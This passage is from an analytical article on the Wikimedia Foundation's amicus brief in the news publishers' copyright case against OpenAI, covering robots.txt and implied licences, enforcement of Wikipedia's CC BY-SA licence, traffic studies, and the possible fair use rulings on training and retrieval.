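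That part of *Parker* is awkward for OpenAI. The Times sued in December 2023. If it waited nearly a year after the March announcement to block the program, it did so only after suing, and OpenAI would have to explain how the newspaper was consenting to copies while suing over them. The Times also says it spent months negotiating for payment, which is hard to reconcile with silent consent to free copying.

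*Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013) is the main contrary case. Meltwater argued that it could copy news articles because the websites had not used robots.txt to keep its crawler out. Judge Cote rejected the argument partly because it would have made copyright owners responsible for preventing unauthorised copying. She also worried that, under that rule, a publisher could not let in search engines without letting in every other crawler.

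OpenAI replies that Meltwater had offered no expert evidence on robots.txt, so Judge Cote wrongly assumed that the file could only admit or refuse all crawlers. Publishers can refuse OpenAI's programs one by one, so this reply answers her worry about search engines well. But it does not explain why publishers should have to object to each new program before copyright protects them.

None of these three trial court decisions binds Judge Stein, though *Meltwater* is the closest because it concerns news articles. The argument for an implied licence is stronger for direct visits than for Bing snippets, because a publisher could not stop the snippets by blocking OpenAI's browsing program. Since OpenAI no longer promises that the program will obey robots.txt, a publisher's failure to use the file is now weaker evidence that it consents.

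The argument is even weaker against Wikipedia, whose volunteer contributors have already set out their terms. Under CC BY-SA, a condition is waived only if the licensor expressly agrees, so allowing crawlers to access the site is poor evidence that the contributors gave up their right to credit.

### The legal effect of robots.txt

Ziff Davis accused OpenAI of copying its pages even though the robots.txt files on its sites disallowed GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. Ziff Davis relied on a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids circumventing technology that controls access to copyrighted work.

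Stein dismissed that claim in December 2025 for two reasons. He found that robots.txt does not control access any more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn, because a crawler can ignore it. He also found that ignoring the file is not circumvention, which requires something like breaking encryption or hacking into a computer. He distinguished an older case in which a robots.txt file had prevented people from viewing archived pages through the Wayback Machine.

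The ruling means that disobeying robots.txt doesn't by itself violate that section. It did not decide whether a publisher that leaves the file open consents to copying, or whether copying against the file's instructions is fair use. Both sides can use the lawn comparison. OpenAI can say that a landowner who knows how to put up a sign and doesn't may not mind people walking across. The publishers can say that a missing sign is not an invitation, and that a posted sign shows the owner refused.

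A server-level block is different because it stops the server from sending the page. A program disguised to get past the block would look more like someone climbing a fence, but Judge Stein did not have to consider that situation.

### Answers that mix licences

A chatbot often uses several pages in one reply, and their licences may conflict. Suppose ChatGPT combines a paragraph from Wikipedia's Tay Bridge article with one from an engineering website whose licence, CC BY-NC-SA, forbids commercial use. According to Creative Commons' list of compatible licences, adaptations of the website's text may be released only under non-commercial terms, but Wikipedia's licence, CC BY-SA, requires adaptations of its text to remain available for commercial use. If the model blended the wording of both into one paragraph, OpenAI could not satisfy both licences without special permission.

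The non-commercial restriction would cause problems earlier than the credit and share-alike conditions. Those apply when someone shares a work publicly, but the Creative Commons primer explains that the non-commercial restriction covers every use that needs copyright permission. For a commercial chatbot, that could include copying the page into the prompt.

These conflicts arise mainly when ChatGPT merges protected wording from different pages, so they would affect fewer answers than one might expect. ChatGPT can freely combine facts from ten pages, and it can quote two sources separately with a credit for each. OpenAI could instruct the model to avoid merging such wording, or have Browse skip pages with licences that it can't follow.

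A chatbot would first have to know which licence applies. Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026) notes, in discussing training data, that one page may contain an author's text, other people's comments and a third party's images, while the developer knows only the page's address. Retrieval has the same problem. The licence is easier to identify on Wikipedia than on most sites because its article text has a standard one, although images can have different ones.

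Wikipedia's volunteers also can't license rights that belong to someone else. If Sag is right that short plot summaries may infringe copyright, a chatbot could credit Wikipedia correctly for a novel's plot summary and its operator could still face a claim from the novelist.

### Who can enforce Wikipedia's licence

Wikipedia's volunteers keep the copyright in what they write. About 250,000 of them work on more than 67 million articles each month, according to Folha de S.Paulo. The Foundation holds only a non-exclusive licence to their text, as any other reuser does. American law lets only the owner of an exclusive right sue for infringement, so the Foundation generally can't sue OpenAI over the volunteers' work.

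A volunteer could sue over a breach of the licence, but few would pay a lawyer to do it. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source software licence, including the requirement to credit the authors, can infringe copyright. CC BY-SA also grants permission subject to conditions. But an American volunteer would first have to register her work with the Copyright Office and show which words she wrote in an article that hundreds of people may have edited. She would struggle to prove a financial loss on text she gave away, and statutory damages are usually unavailable unless the author registered before the infringement began.

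A breach also ends the reuser's permission automatically, so OpenAI's later internal copies of the same text would be unlicensed. But permission returns if the reuser corrects the breach within 30 days of discovering it. OpenAI could probably add the missing credit in that time, though the authors could still seek a remedy for the earlier violation.

Enforcement appears to have been weak so far. In *Could Wikipedia sue Neri Oxman?*, Reagle wondered whether the Foundation had ever sued anyone over Wikipedia's copyright, on its own behalf or its contributors'. *Commons Captured* (2026), a draft book, reports that Foundation executives acknowledged in April 2024 that most of their enterprise customers were "not compliant with the letter of the Creative Commons rules". The Foundation's lawyers were also unsure, in an earlier Wikilegal note, *Copyright Analysis of ChatGPT*, whether copying Wikipedia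 on a massive scale without attribution would violate the licence.

The Foundation could sue for breach of its website's terms instead, but federal copyright law may block such a claim. The lyrics website Genius brought a similar claim against Google, which it accused of copying song transcriptions that Genius displayed but did not own. The Second Circuit rejected the claim in 2022 because it was too close to a copyright claim. Judge Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's claim for unjust enrichment on similar grounds.

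The Foundation may have a better claim under the law on copyright management information, because that law allows "any person injured" by a violation to sue and protects notices about a work's terms of use as well as authors' names. The Foundation would have to prove that it was injured, that OpenAI knew someone had removed the information without authority, and that OpenAI had reason to know this would aid infringement. OpenAI would again argue fair use, since removing a notice can't aid infringement if the copying was lawful.

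## The claimed danger to the open web from a ruling either way

The Foundation argues that Judge Stein could damage the open web by going too far in either direction. Its announcement, quoted by The A.V. Club, and Folha de S.Paulo's report on the filing describe two chains of events:

- If he reads fair use too narrowly, developers will build fewer AI tools, and open source projects such as Wikipedia will lose software that could help their volunteers.
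- If he reads it too broadly, AI companies will reproduce other people's work without following its licences. Less of that work will stay on the open web, and Wikipedia's volunteers will have fewer sources to cite.

Judge Stein hasn't ruled, so nobody can observe the predicted effects yet. But researchers have measured some of the steps in these predictions, and the results support parts of each.

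### How Wikipedia's volunteers use machine learning

Wikipedia banned AI-generated content earlier in 2026, according to The A.V. Club, but its volunteers use machine-learning tools to check what people write. A ruling against training would threaten those tools only if their developers needed unlicensed text to build them.

Most of the tools that detect vandalism don't need it. ClueBot NG, a program that has removed vandalism from the English Wikipedia since 2010, learned from edits that volunteers had labelled good or bad. The Foundation's own models learn from Wikipedia's record of which edits volunteers reversed. If someone replaces a paragraph about the Tay Bridge with an insult, the model gives that edit a high probability of reversal, so a volunteer can check it first. All the training material comes from Wikipedia and has an open licence. One of the Foundation's models also builds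 on multilingual BERT, a small language model that Google trained on Wikipedia articles in about a hundred languages.

The search for copyright violations uses a tool called CopyPatrol, which sends newly added text to Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker that looks for matching passages in its database of web pages and publications. Turnitin needs copies of other people's work for this, but it doesn't need a language model trained on them. In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), a federal appeals court in Virginia held that Turnitin's owner made fair use of students' essays when it archived them to detect plagiarism. A ruling that collecting pages is unlawful in itself, which is close to what the news plaintiffs want, would threaten this kind of tool more than a ruling against training would.

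The Foundation's warning is more convincing for newer tools. A general-purpose language model could read a Wikipedia article alongside its sources and point out a sentence that none of them supports. Developers have trained nearly all capable models of this kind on large amounts of unlicensed web text. The Foundation prefers models that are open source or "open-weight", meaning the developer publishes the parameters so others can run the model, but most of those depend on similar training data.

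### Open source developers and the cost of licences

If training required permission, OpenAI could afford many licences, while a university laboratory or a volunteer project could afford few. Open source developers might therefore suffer more from a narrow reading of fair use than the companies in this case.

*In re Mosaic*, the California suit over the Books3 collection, involves such a developer, MosaicML, which released its MPT language models for anyone to use, including commercially. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, support the defendants' motion for summary judgment. Their *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026) argues that narrowing fair use would threaten uses that benefit the public.

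In its statement supporting OpenAI, the United States (2026) makes the broader claim that constraining language models through a misunderstanding of fair use "would thwart such creative and scientific progress". Its examples include an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry and Anthropic's work on protein design. These are real achievements, but they came from companies that could pay for at least some of their training text. They show that society would lose something without such models, but they don't show that a licensing requirement would prevent such models from being built.

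Some developers, such as the French company Pleias, already train language models only on public domain and openly licensed material. Pleias's models are much smaller than the leading ones, so they don't prove that open data is enough for every purpose. But they suggest that a Wikipedia tool with a narrow task, such as sorting edits or finding articles without sources, could survive a ruling against OpenAI on training. Such a ruling also couldn't remove the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

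### Blocking crawlers and closing pages to readers

News publishers began refusing AI crawlers long before any ruling from Judge Stein. PPC Land cites research by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at the University of Oxford, which found that 48 percent of the most widely used news websites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. More recently, PPC Land's *Blocking AI crawlers backfired* reported that about 80 percent of top news publishers use robots.txt to refuse language model crawlers. The two figures cover different groups of websites and crawlers, so the gap between them doesn't measure growth precisely.

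If a publisher uses robots.txt to block OpenAI's crawler, Wikipedia volunteers can still read its articles in a browser. They are affected only if the publisher also adds a paywall or takes articles down. Even then, Wikipedia's rules allow them to cite paywalled articles and printed books, and the Wikipedia Library gives experienced volunteers free access to many subscription databases.

Source checking suffers most. In *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, a white paper commissioned by Wikimedia's Swiss chapter, Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026) argue that the early web made Wikipedia's verifiability policy practical on a large scale because anyone could follow a link to the source. A reader who can open a cited news story may notice that Wikipedia has the wrong date and correct it, but probably won't if the story is behind a paywall. Wikipedia also relies on the Internet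 Archive for saved copies of pages that have disappeared, and a publisher that wants to keep AI companies out might block the Archive's crawler too.

Blocking can also hurt publishers. Researchers compared news sites that had blocked AI crawlers with sites that had not yet done so, and found that monthly visits, as estimated by the analytics company SimilarWeb, fell 23.1 percent after blocking. PPC Land's *Blocking AI crawlers cost news publishers 7% of traffic, study finds* describes a later version with data up to February 2026 and a much smaller loss. Such a large revision is a reason for caution about both figures. If blocking does reduce traffic, however, publishers have a commercial reason to allow at least some crawlers.

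Wikipedia could lose more if publishers shrink or shut down than if they restrict access, because volunteers can't cite reporting that publishers never did. That danger depends on whether chatbots draw away the readers who fund journalism, directly or through advertising.

### Avi Goldfarb's study of the publishers' traffic

OpenAI hired the economist Avi Goldfarb to find out whether ChatGPT had reduced visits to the news plaintiffs' websites. He used data on individuals to study how their visits changed after they started using ChatGPT. This is better than looking only at a site's total traffic, which can rise in an election year or fall after a change in Google's rankings. He found no impact on the sites of the Times, the Daily News group or Ziff Davis.

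Goldfarb didn't have enough individual data to repeat the analysis for the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. He examined overall traffic to their sites instead and again found no impact, but this weaker method can't easily separate ChatGPT's effect from whatever else happened at the same time.

The plaintiffs' experts criticise Goldfarb's analysis. OpenAI mentions their criticism in its motion without explaining it, and complains that they offer no measurement of their own showing that ChatGPT caused a decline. PPC Land reports that the publishers also rely on OpenAI's burden of proof. That may be enough to resist the motion, but it isn't evidence that readers left.

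A finding of no impact still warrants caution. People who take up ChatGPT may differ from people who don't, for example by becoming more interested in technology news. A study can also miss a loss that is small compared with the ordinary variation in browsing, and OpenAI's summary gives no margin of error.

Independent research is partly consistent with Goldfarb's result. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* used browsing records from 2022 and 2023 to compare people who had started using language models with people who hadn't yet. New users eventually made over 20 percent fewer searches on traditional search engines. Their visits to the most popular websites didn't change, but their visits to smaller websites fell significantly. The Times could therefore keep its readers while a local paper or a specialist magazine loses some. Wikipedia's volunteers cite large and small publications,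 and a small one may be the only source on a subject such as a town council or a rare beetle.

Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) report a more optimistic result in *Beyond Search*. In a nationally representative panel covering 2019 to 2024, people visited more distinct websites after they began using language models. They didn't necessarily read more, since they could have spent less time on each site, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that chatbot users stop exploring the web.

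The publishers' finances don't settle the matter either. OpenAI points out that the Times passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025, and PPC Land reports that its digital advertising revenue rose 20.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Ziff Davis, which depends more on advertising, wrote down the value of its health business by $54.8 million in August 2026 as that business's advertising revenue fell. The effect of ChatGPT can't be isolated from either company's results.

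### The larger effect of Google

The clearest evidence that AI answers reduce visits to publishers concerns Google, which isn't a defendant in this case. Google places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. PPC Land reports a randomised experiment in which these summaries cut clicks to publishers by 39.8 percent. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of traffic before and after the summaries were introduced.

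UCLA Anderson Review gives examples of how falling search traffic can hurt publishers. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55 percent between April 2022 and April 2025, and it cut 21 percent of its staff. Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026 because of what it called the "decimation of search traffic". These declines may have several causes, including changes to Google's rankings. AI Overviews didn't exist in 2022, when the Business Insider figures begin.

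The news plaintiffs try to connect OpenAI with the same problem by comparing how many pages a company's crawlers collect with how many visitors it sends back. Their brief cites June 2025 ratios of 18 to 1 for Google and 1,500 to 1 for OpenAI, from the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare's published figure for OpenAI in mid-2025 was lower, at 1,091 to 1. By either figure, OpenAI sent publishers few visitors for the amount it copied. But the ratio also rises when OpenAI collects more pages for training, even if no reader has left, so it can't measure how many readers ChatGPT took from publishers.

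### Wikipedia's readers and servers

The Foundation reported in October 2025 that people were viewing fewer Wikipedia pages. It had recently improved its bot detection after finding that unusual traffic in the spring, which had appeared human, was largely automated. It then recalculated its earlier figures with the new method, so the decline isn't simply the result of removing bots from the later months.

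Copyhype, a blog about copyright law, cites more recent figures from a July 2026 New York Times article. The table lists them alongside the Foundation's figures and those in the Swiss chapter's white paper.

| Measure | Figure | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human page views | Down about 8% | Several months of 2025, compared with the same months of 2024 | Wikimedia Foundation |
| Share of human traffic that came from search engines | Down from 48% to 36% | 2022 to 2025 | Tarkowski and Valdelli |
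| Bandwidth used to download images, video and other media | Up 50% | January 2024 to April 2025 | Wikimedia Foundation |
| Share of the most expensive traffic that came from bots of all kinds | 65% | April 2025 | Wikimedia Foundation |
| Share of the most bandwidth-intensive traffic that came from bots associated with AI training | Nearly one third | Mid-2026 | Copyhype, citing the New York Times |

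Tarkowski and Valdelli attribute almost all of Wikipedia's loss of human visitors to a 22 percent fall in referrals from Google. Their figures are not entirely consistent, because if search visits had fallen 22 percent and other visits had stayed the same, search would still have supplied about 42 percent of traffic, not 36 percent. But a decline in visits from Google suggests that Google's own answers, and not only ChatGPT, are keeping people away from Wikipedia.

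ChatGPT appears to have had some effect too. Columbia Journalism Review describes a study by researchers at Columbia Business School, MIT and Dartmouth, who found that Wikipedia had lost a significant number of visitors since ChatGPT's launch. The loss was greatest for articles that most resembled what ChatGPT would write on the same subject. This pattern is evidence of ChatGPT's effect, because a general decline in interest in Wikipedia wouldn't obviously affect those articles more than others.

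The finding also complicates the Foundation's distinction between training and retrieval. If ChatGPT drew readers away from Wikipedia before Browse existed, it did so because of training, which the Foundation considers likely fair use.

### Server costs, lost readers and lost credit

Complaints about AI and the open web often combine three harms, but copyright law treats them very differently.

Server costs come mostly from bulk downloading. When many people read the same article, Wikimedia can serve it cheaply from a saved copy in a nearby data centre. When a crawler downloads millions of obscure pages, Wikimedia's central servers have to fetch many of them separately, which is why bots accounted for 65 percent of the most expensive traffic but only about 35 percent of page views. "There is a literal dollar cost to that behavior," the Foundation's chief executive, Bernadette Meehan, told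 the New York Times.

A copyright ruling would do little about this cost. Wikipedia's licence already allows anyone to copy its text, so a crawler that follows every licence condition can still overload a server. The Foundation has also argued that scraping isn't a copyright "use", which would leave it to rely on technical limits, its terms of use and negotiation to control crawlers. Much of the growth in bandwidth also came from images and video, while this case is about text.

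Lost readers matter because of a cycle that Tarkowski and Valdelli describe. Search engines sent people to articles, where they saw requests for money and could start editing. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, may show what happens when such a cycle weakens. According to *AI Giants Share Wikipedia's Costs*, people asked 200,000 questions a month there in 2014 and 50,000 a month in late 2025. The decline began well before ChatGPT existed, so chatbots can't be the whole explanation.

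A ruling against retrieval could help news publishers with this problem, since OpenAI would have to pay for their articles or stop fetching them. It would help Wikipedia much less, because Wikipedia's licence would still let OpenAI fetch its articles, and OpenAI's answers could still satisfy people who would otherwise have visited the site. A link might bring some of them back.

Lost credit is the harm that a copyright ruling can do the most to address. If retrieval isn't fair use, a chatbot that reproduces a volunteer's wording will have to follow the licence and credit the source. Tarkowski and Valdelli fear that Wikipedia could become a "dark commons", a resource that AI products depend on but that their users never see. Credit in chatbot answers would ease that fear, except when the chatbot uses only facts from Wikipedia, not its wording, or answers from its training instead of retrieving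 a page.

### Wikimedia Enterprise

A ruling could also affect the Foundation's business, Wikimedia Enterprise, which launched in 2021 and sells companies fast and reliable access to Wikimedia's data. Paying customers can get daily copies, a live stream of changes and support. Google became a customer in 2022. In January 2026, the Foundation announced Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners, without disclosing the financial terms.

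*AI Giants Share Wikipedia's Costs* names Enterprise alongside donations as the Foundation's chief source of revenue. This overstates Enterprise's role, at least in its early years. In the financial year ending in June 2023, Enterprise brought in about $3 million of the Foundation's roughly $180 million in revenue. The newer deals have probably increased its share, but donations have paid for most of Wikipedia.

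A ruling against retrieval could help this business, because a company that had to credit Wikipedia's pages correctly might prefer an official data feed that supplied each article's licence and source. A ruling that training requires permission could also help, though less obviously. Openly licensed text would become more valuable, and AI companies might pay more for convenient access to Wikipedia. The Foundation argues that training is likely fair use, so it supports a result that could reduce demand for its own product.

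Another possible conflict is that Microsoft, a defendant in the case, is a customer of Enterprise. OpenAI isn't among the customers the Foundation has announced. Rijo reports that the Foundation told Judge Stein nobody else paid for its brief, but that statement covers only the cost of preparing and submitting it. Nothing suggests that Microsoft influenced the argument, and the Foundation's position on retrieval goes against Microsoft's. Still, the Foundation supplies the industry while also representing people who give their work away.

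### The argument that fair use for training closes the web

Some critics reject the Foundation's view that the danger comes mainly from retrieval. Copyhype argues that courts should count the costs of training as well as its benefits, using Wikipedia as its main example. If AI companies can copy without permission, they keep the profits while websites pay for the servers, and the money the Foundation spends on managing crawlers can't go to its volunteers or readers.

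Copyhype also cites an April 2025 survey by the Confederation of Open Access Repositories, whose members make research papers free to read. AI bots had scraped the sites of more than 90 percent of the 66 members surveyed, and about two thirds of those had service disruptions. The confederation's director, Kathleen Shearer, said that repositories welcomed reuse in a sense but that some of the bots were "super aggressive".

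These costs are real, but a server bill isn't a lost sale or licence fee, so it fits poorly under the fourth fair use factor. Copyhype replies that the Supreme Court considered the public benefits of copying in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), so a court that counts those benefits should also count the public costs. That is a reasonable point about consistency, but making AI companies get permission would not by itself reduce the load their crawlers put on servers, especially on sites that have already given everyone permission.

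Copyhype's more general argument is harder for the Foundation to answer. Copyright lets a publisher put an article on the open web while keeping control over certain uses of it. If training is fair use, a publisher that objects to it can no longer rely on copyright and has to block the crawler at the server or put up a paywall.

The evidence on blocking supports this view. OpenAI introduced GPTBot, its training crawler, in August 2023, and by the end of that year nearly half of the leading news sites in the Reuters Institute's study were blocking OpenAI's crawlers. Retrieval was still a minor part of ChatGPT at the time, so many of those publishers were probably objecting to training. If blocking makes the web more closed, a ruling that training is fair use could close it further by encouraging more blocking, even if Judge Stein ruled against OpenAI on retrieval.

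The restrictions could also hurt the open source developers the Foundation wants to protect. Many depend on Common Crawl's free index because they can't afford to collect billions of pages themselves. In April 2026 the News/Media Alliance, a trade group for publishers, demanded that Common Crawl stop enabling unauthorised use of its members' articles. OpenAI can replace missing pages by crawling the web itself or signing contracts with publishers, but a small developer may have no substitute.

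## What the court can do with the distinction

The Wikimedia Foundation wants Judge Stein to reach different answers on training and retrieval, while OpenAI and the news publishers both want him to treat the two alike. OpenAI says that both are fair use. The publishers say that neither is, because, as PayAuthors summarises their argument, both copy articles for their original purpose of delivering news to readers.

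The law allows him to rule differently on training and retrieval. The Supreme Court wrote in *Warhol* that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), it let people record television programmes at home to watch later, but suggested that selling the same recordings might be unlawful. In *Google Books*, the Second Circuit separately examined Google's search function, its snippets and the copies it gave to partner libraries, and approved all three for different reasons.

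Judge Stein can also grant summary judgment on part of a defence and leave the rest for trial. He could reach the Foundation's result without relying on its brief, by accepting OpenAI's argument on training and the publishers' argument on retrieval.

### Fair use for both

If OpenAI wins on both model training and web retrieval, it can go on doing both without permission, at least in the ways the judge has considered. The publishers would lose their most valuable claims, but they could still sue over particular answers that reproduce an article's wording. They could also block OpenAI's programs or charge for access to paywalled articles.

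No plaintiff in the case owns Wikipedia's text, so the ruling wouldn't formally decide anything about it. But OpenAI could argue that the ruling's reasoning also covers encyclopedia articles, and so it may disregard Wikipedia's licence.

### Fair use for training only

Under the outcome the Foundation wants, OpenAI would keep its models but owe damages for the articles that Browse copied unlawfully. It would also have to license such articles, skip them or redesign the service. Judge Stein wouldn't have to order OpenAI to stop, because courts weigh several considerations before granting an injunction.

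A ruling that only retrieval infringes would greatly reduce what OpenAI might owe. Statutory damages normally range from $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The court makes one award per work, however many times the defendant copied it. Under such a ruling, only the articles that Browse copied would count. If there were 50,000 of them and the judge counted each separately, the minimum would be $37.5 million. If training infringed too, the minimum would be about $4.7 billion for the 6.3 million works that OpenAI says the plaintiffs' experts trace to training, assuming the publishers had registered them all in time.

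A developer can win on training and still pay heavily, as Anthropic did in *Bartz*. Bloomberg Law notes that Anthropic's settlement stemmed from claims over pirate libraries, so it is a poor guide to the value of the publishers' retrieval claims.

The publishers would recover nothing for the use of their archives in training, but they would have more power to charge for current news.

The ruling's effect on Wikipedia would depend largely on the judge's reasons. He might find that ChatGPT's summary of an article serves the same purpose as the article. That reasoning would apply to an encyclopedia as well as to a newspaper. But if he relied on the publishers' lost licence fees, OpenAI could reply that Wikipedia's volunteers charge nothing for their text and so have no fees to lose. The Foundation could then have the ruling it asked for but struggle to use it to make chatbots give credit.

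### Fair use for neither

A loss on both would expose OpenAI to the larger damages figure and possibly to an order to destroy infringing copies. The Times asked in its original complaint for the destruction of models and training sets that incorporate its work. The seven models in the case are old, so destroying them might not hurt OpenAI much by itself, but the ruling would encourage suits over newer models.

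According to PayAuthors, the publishers say OpenAI's and Microsoft's own experts admit that the models didn't need news articles to learn general patterns. Such an admission would help the publishers under *Warhol*. It also suggests that OpenAI could train future models without these articles, so a ruling against OpenAI may harm AI development less than the company's supporters fear.

OpenAI could still train on Wikipedia under CC BY-SA. The licence could cause more trouble for developers who publish their models, since a court might treat a model as an adaptation of the text. The Foundation prefers published models for its own tools, so it has reason to fear such a ruling.

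(Judge Stein could in theory approve retrieval and reject training, for example if he accepted the market dilution theory but thought that Browse took only facts.)

### A trial on disputed facts

The Supreme Court held in *Google v. Oracle* that fair use is ultimately a legal question for judges, although a jury may have to decide the underlying facts. In the news cases, those facts could include how often Browse opened the publishers' articles and whether the publishers lost readers to ChatGPT. The parties disagree about both, and the publishers say OpenAI's sample of chat logs is unreliable.

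The book authors' case may have less need for a jury. The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) explains that the judge will decide on a stipulated factual record, one the parties have agreed on. Much of the remaining dispute is about how to interpret the figures. Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing tools, describes Microsoft's 23 November filing in a news item, *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026). Microsoft told the court that print sales of 125 of the authors' older books declined more slowly after ChatGPT and Copilot launched than before. The authors' expert extracted 437 verbatim passages from 43 of 212 books, while Copilot's logs contained none from 202 titles.

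All of those figures could be correct, since some measure forced extraction and others measure ordinary use. Sales of a book often fall fastest in its first years, so a slower decline later doesn't prove that chatbots did no harm.

A trial would leave OpenAI and the publishers uncertain for longer and might push them to settle. It would change nothing for Wikipedia in the meantime. Judge Stein could also rule on training now and send retrieval to trial, because the evidence about retrieval is more contested.

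### How the Foundation's brief compares with others

Albanese counted 52 amicus briefs by the deadline of 30 October: 26 for the plaintiffs, 18 for the defendants and eight neutral. Judge Stein later approved 56, which split in much the same way. A brief's neutrality can be hard to judge. Hendrix describes one from the Human Consent Foundation and Creative Artists Agency that advocated no outcome, but its argument that training licences are workable favours the plaintiffs.

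Several of the filings distinguish training from what a chatbot shows its users, but they draw the line differently from the Foundation.

The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which supports OpenAI, considers training among the most clearly transformative uses a court has evaluated. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, quotes the association's explanation that developers analyse works instead of copying them "to be consumed or distributed". The Foundation reaches a similar conclusion on training. But the association's explanation is harder to apply to Browse, which fetches an article to tell a reader what is in it.

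Sag, who also filed for neither party, argues that technical copying is fair if it doesn't communicate an author's original expression to a new audience, unless it causes significant market harm. If a judge applied that principle to retrieval, OpenAI could defend copying a page whenever the answer contained only facts. The Foundation is more suspicious of retrieval because it also objects to the loss of contact between writers and readers.

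Edward Lee, a law professor who filed a brief with Rebecca Tushnet in support of fair use, ties training to outputs more closely than the Foundation does. Lee (2025) told a Senate committee that a model which routinely produced infringing outputs might not be fair use "even in the training", because its safeguards were insufficient. He agreed with the results in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, where the plaintiffs hadn't shown such outputs.

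Lee's warning applies best to text that a model memorised. When Browse puts an article in the prompt and the model repeats a paragraph, the repetition is evidence about retrieval but gives a court little evidence about what training did. The Foundation therefore has a good reason to distinguish training from retrieval.

The Copyright Alliance disagrees with the first step of the Foundation's reasoning. It argues that training has no transformative purpose, and that even a transformative purpose wouldn't decide the fair use question.

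### The Justice Department's statement of interest

The Justice Department supported OpenAI on 1 September, three days before the parties filed their main motions. Federal law lets the department submit its views without the judge's permission. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), the department divides the process into acquisition, training and output, and says each stage may raise separate copyright questions. It then concentrates on training.

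The department calls training "extraordinarily transformative", for much the same reason as OpenAI. It says training can't by itself replace an article, because training shows nothing to the public. An answer that reconstructs an article might not be transformative, but the department wants the court to judge that answer separately and not count it against training. It says a "tiny sliver" of such answers wouldn't justify a remedy that cuts off training or threatens it with massive liability.

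The department also rejects market dilution. In its view, a new work that copies no protected expression can't cause the kind of market harm that counts, even if it competes in the same genre. It accuses Judge Chhabria of treating training and outputs in *Kadrey* as a single use. Its example is Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. On Chhabria's reasoning, the department says, she would have owed Hemingway for everything she later published. But one novelist can't flood a market with books, so the comparison leaves out scale, which was Chhabria's main concern.

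Some of the department's arguments are about policy. It warns that a licensing requirement would threaten national security, favour the few companies that could afford the fees, and subsidise "old mainstream media companies". Sag would be surprised if a court gave such concerns as the reason for its interpretation of the fair use statute, though they might influence a judge indirectly.

The department doesn't discuss retrieval, in which the software fetches a page. It describes a chatbot's answers as the product of training and the developer's filters. It comes closest to retrieval in a footnote, where it says that publishers can sell developers "specialized access" to real-time and paywalled content, and have done so, whether or not training is fair use. It doesn't say when the law would require such a deal.

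Either side could extend the department's reasoning to Browse. OpenAI can point to the department's view that an answer without substantial similarity causes no relevant harm. The publishers can reply that because each use is analyzed separately, OpenAI must justify fetching an article separately from training, and that fetching doesn't involve learning statistical patterns from the article.

The publishers asked Judge Stein to give the Justice Department's statement "no weight at all". PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026) reports their objection that the department wrote it before seeing the parties' evidence, which is a fair criticism of the statement's claims about market harm. The publishers also said that the department didn't engage with the Copyright Office's 2025 report and departed from a White House framework that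 encourages licensing. These two complaints go too far, because the department does dispute the report's view of dilution, though only in a footnote, and the framework it quotes says that training doesn't violate copyright law.

Some who agree with the department have reservations. Sag finds its separation of training and outputs "a little bit too categorical". He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces close imitations of them, and says it would be artificial to ignore those imitations when judging the training. Techdirt's *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* supports the argument but predicts that judges will be sceptical, because the department has damaged its credibility in other cases.

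### Limits on the Foundation's influence

As Rijo points out, the Foundation's brief is advocacy, not evidence, so neither side can cross-examine anyone about the brief's claim that retrieval separates writers from readers. Judge Stein would need supporting evidence from the parties before treating that claim as a fact in the case.

Another weakness of the Foundation's argument that scraping falls outside copyright is that OpenAI doesn't make it. Courts usually decline to decide a case on an argument that none of the parties has made.

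Judge Stein's decision will not bind other trial judges, including those hearing the suits against Cohere and Perplexity in the same courthouse. The losing side can appeal to the Second Circuit, which would consider the legal question afresh. Its decision would bind federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. An appeal normally must wait until the whole case ends, unless the trial judge allows an earlier one, so a split ruling could take years to become settled law. The Foundation could ask to file another brief in the appeal.

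### Where the motions stand

The Authors Guild reported on 24 November 2026 that both sides had finished their summary judgment briefs in the book authors' case. The court had not yet scheduled a hearing.

Judge Stein has not yet ruled on fair use. The issue that matters most to the Foundation will take a little longer in the news cases, because the extra round of briefs on OpenAI's retrieval and outputs runs until 18 December.

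OpenAI has responded to the Foundation only indirectly. On 30 October, the day after the Foundation filed its brief, OpenAI accused the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday" and published excerpts from 20 filings that support fair use for training. Rijo notes that OpenAI left out the Foundation, although the Foundation agrees with it on training. OpenAI quoted Sag, who also filed for neither party on 29 October, so neutrality can't explain the omission. The Foundation's opposition to retrieval is a more likely reason, though OpenAI described its list as only a selection.
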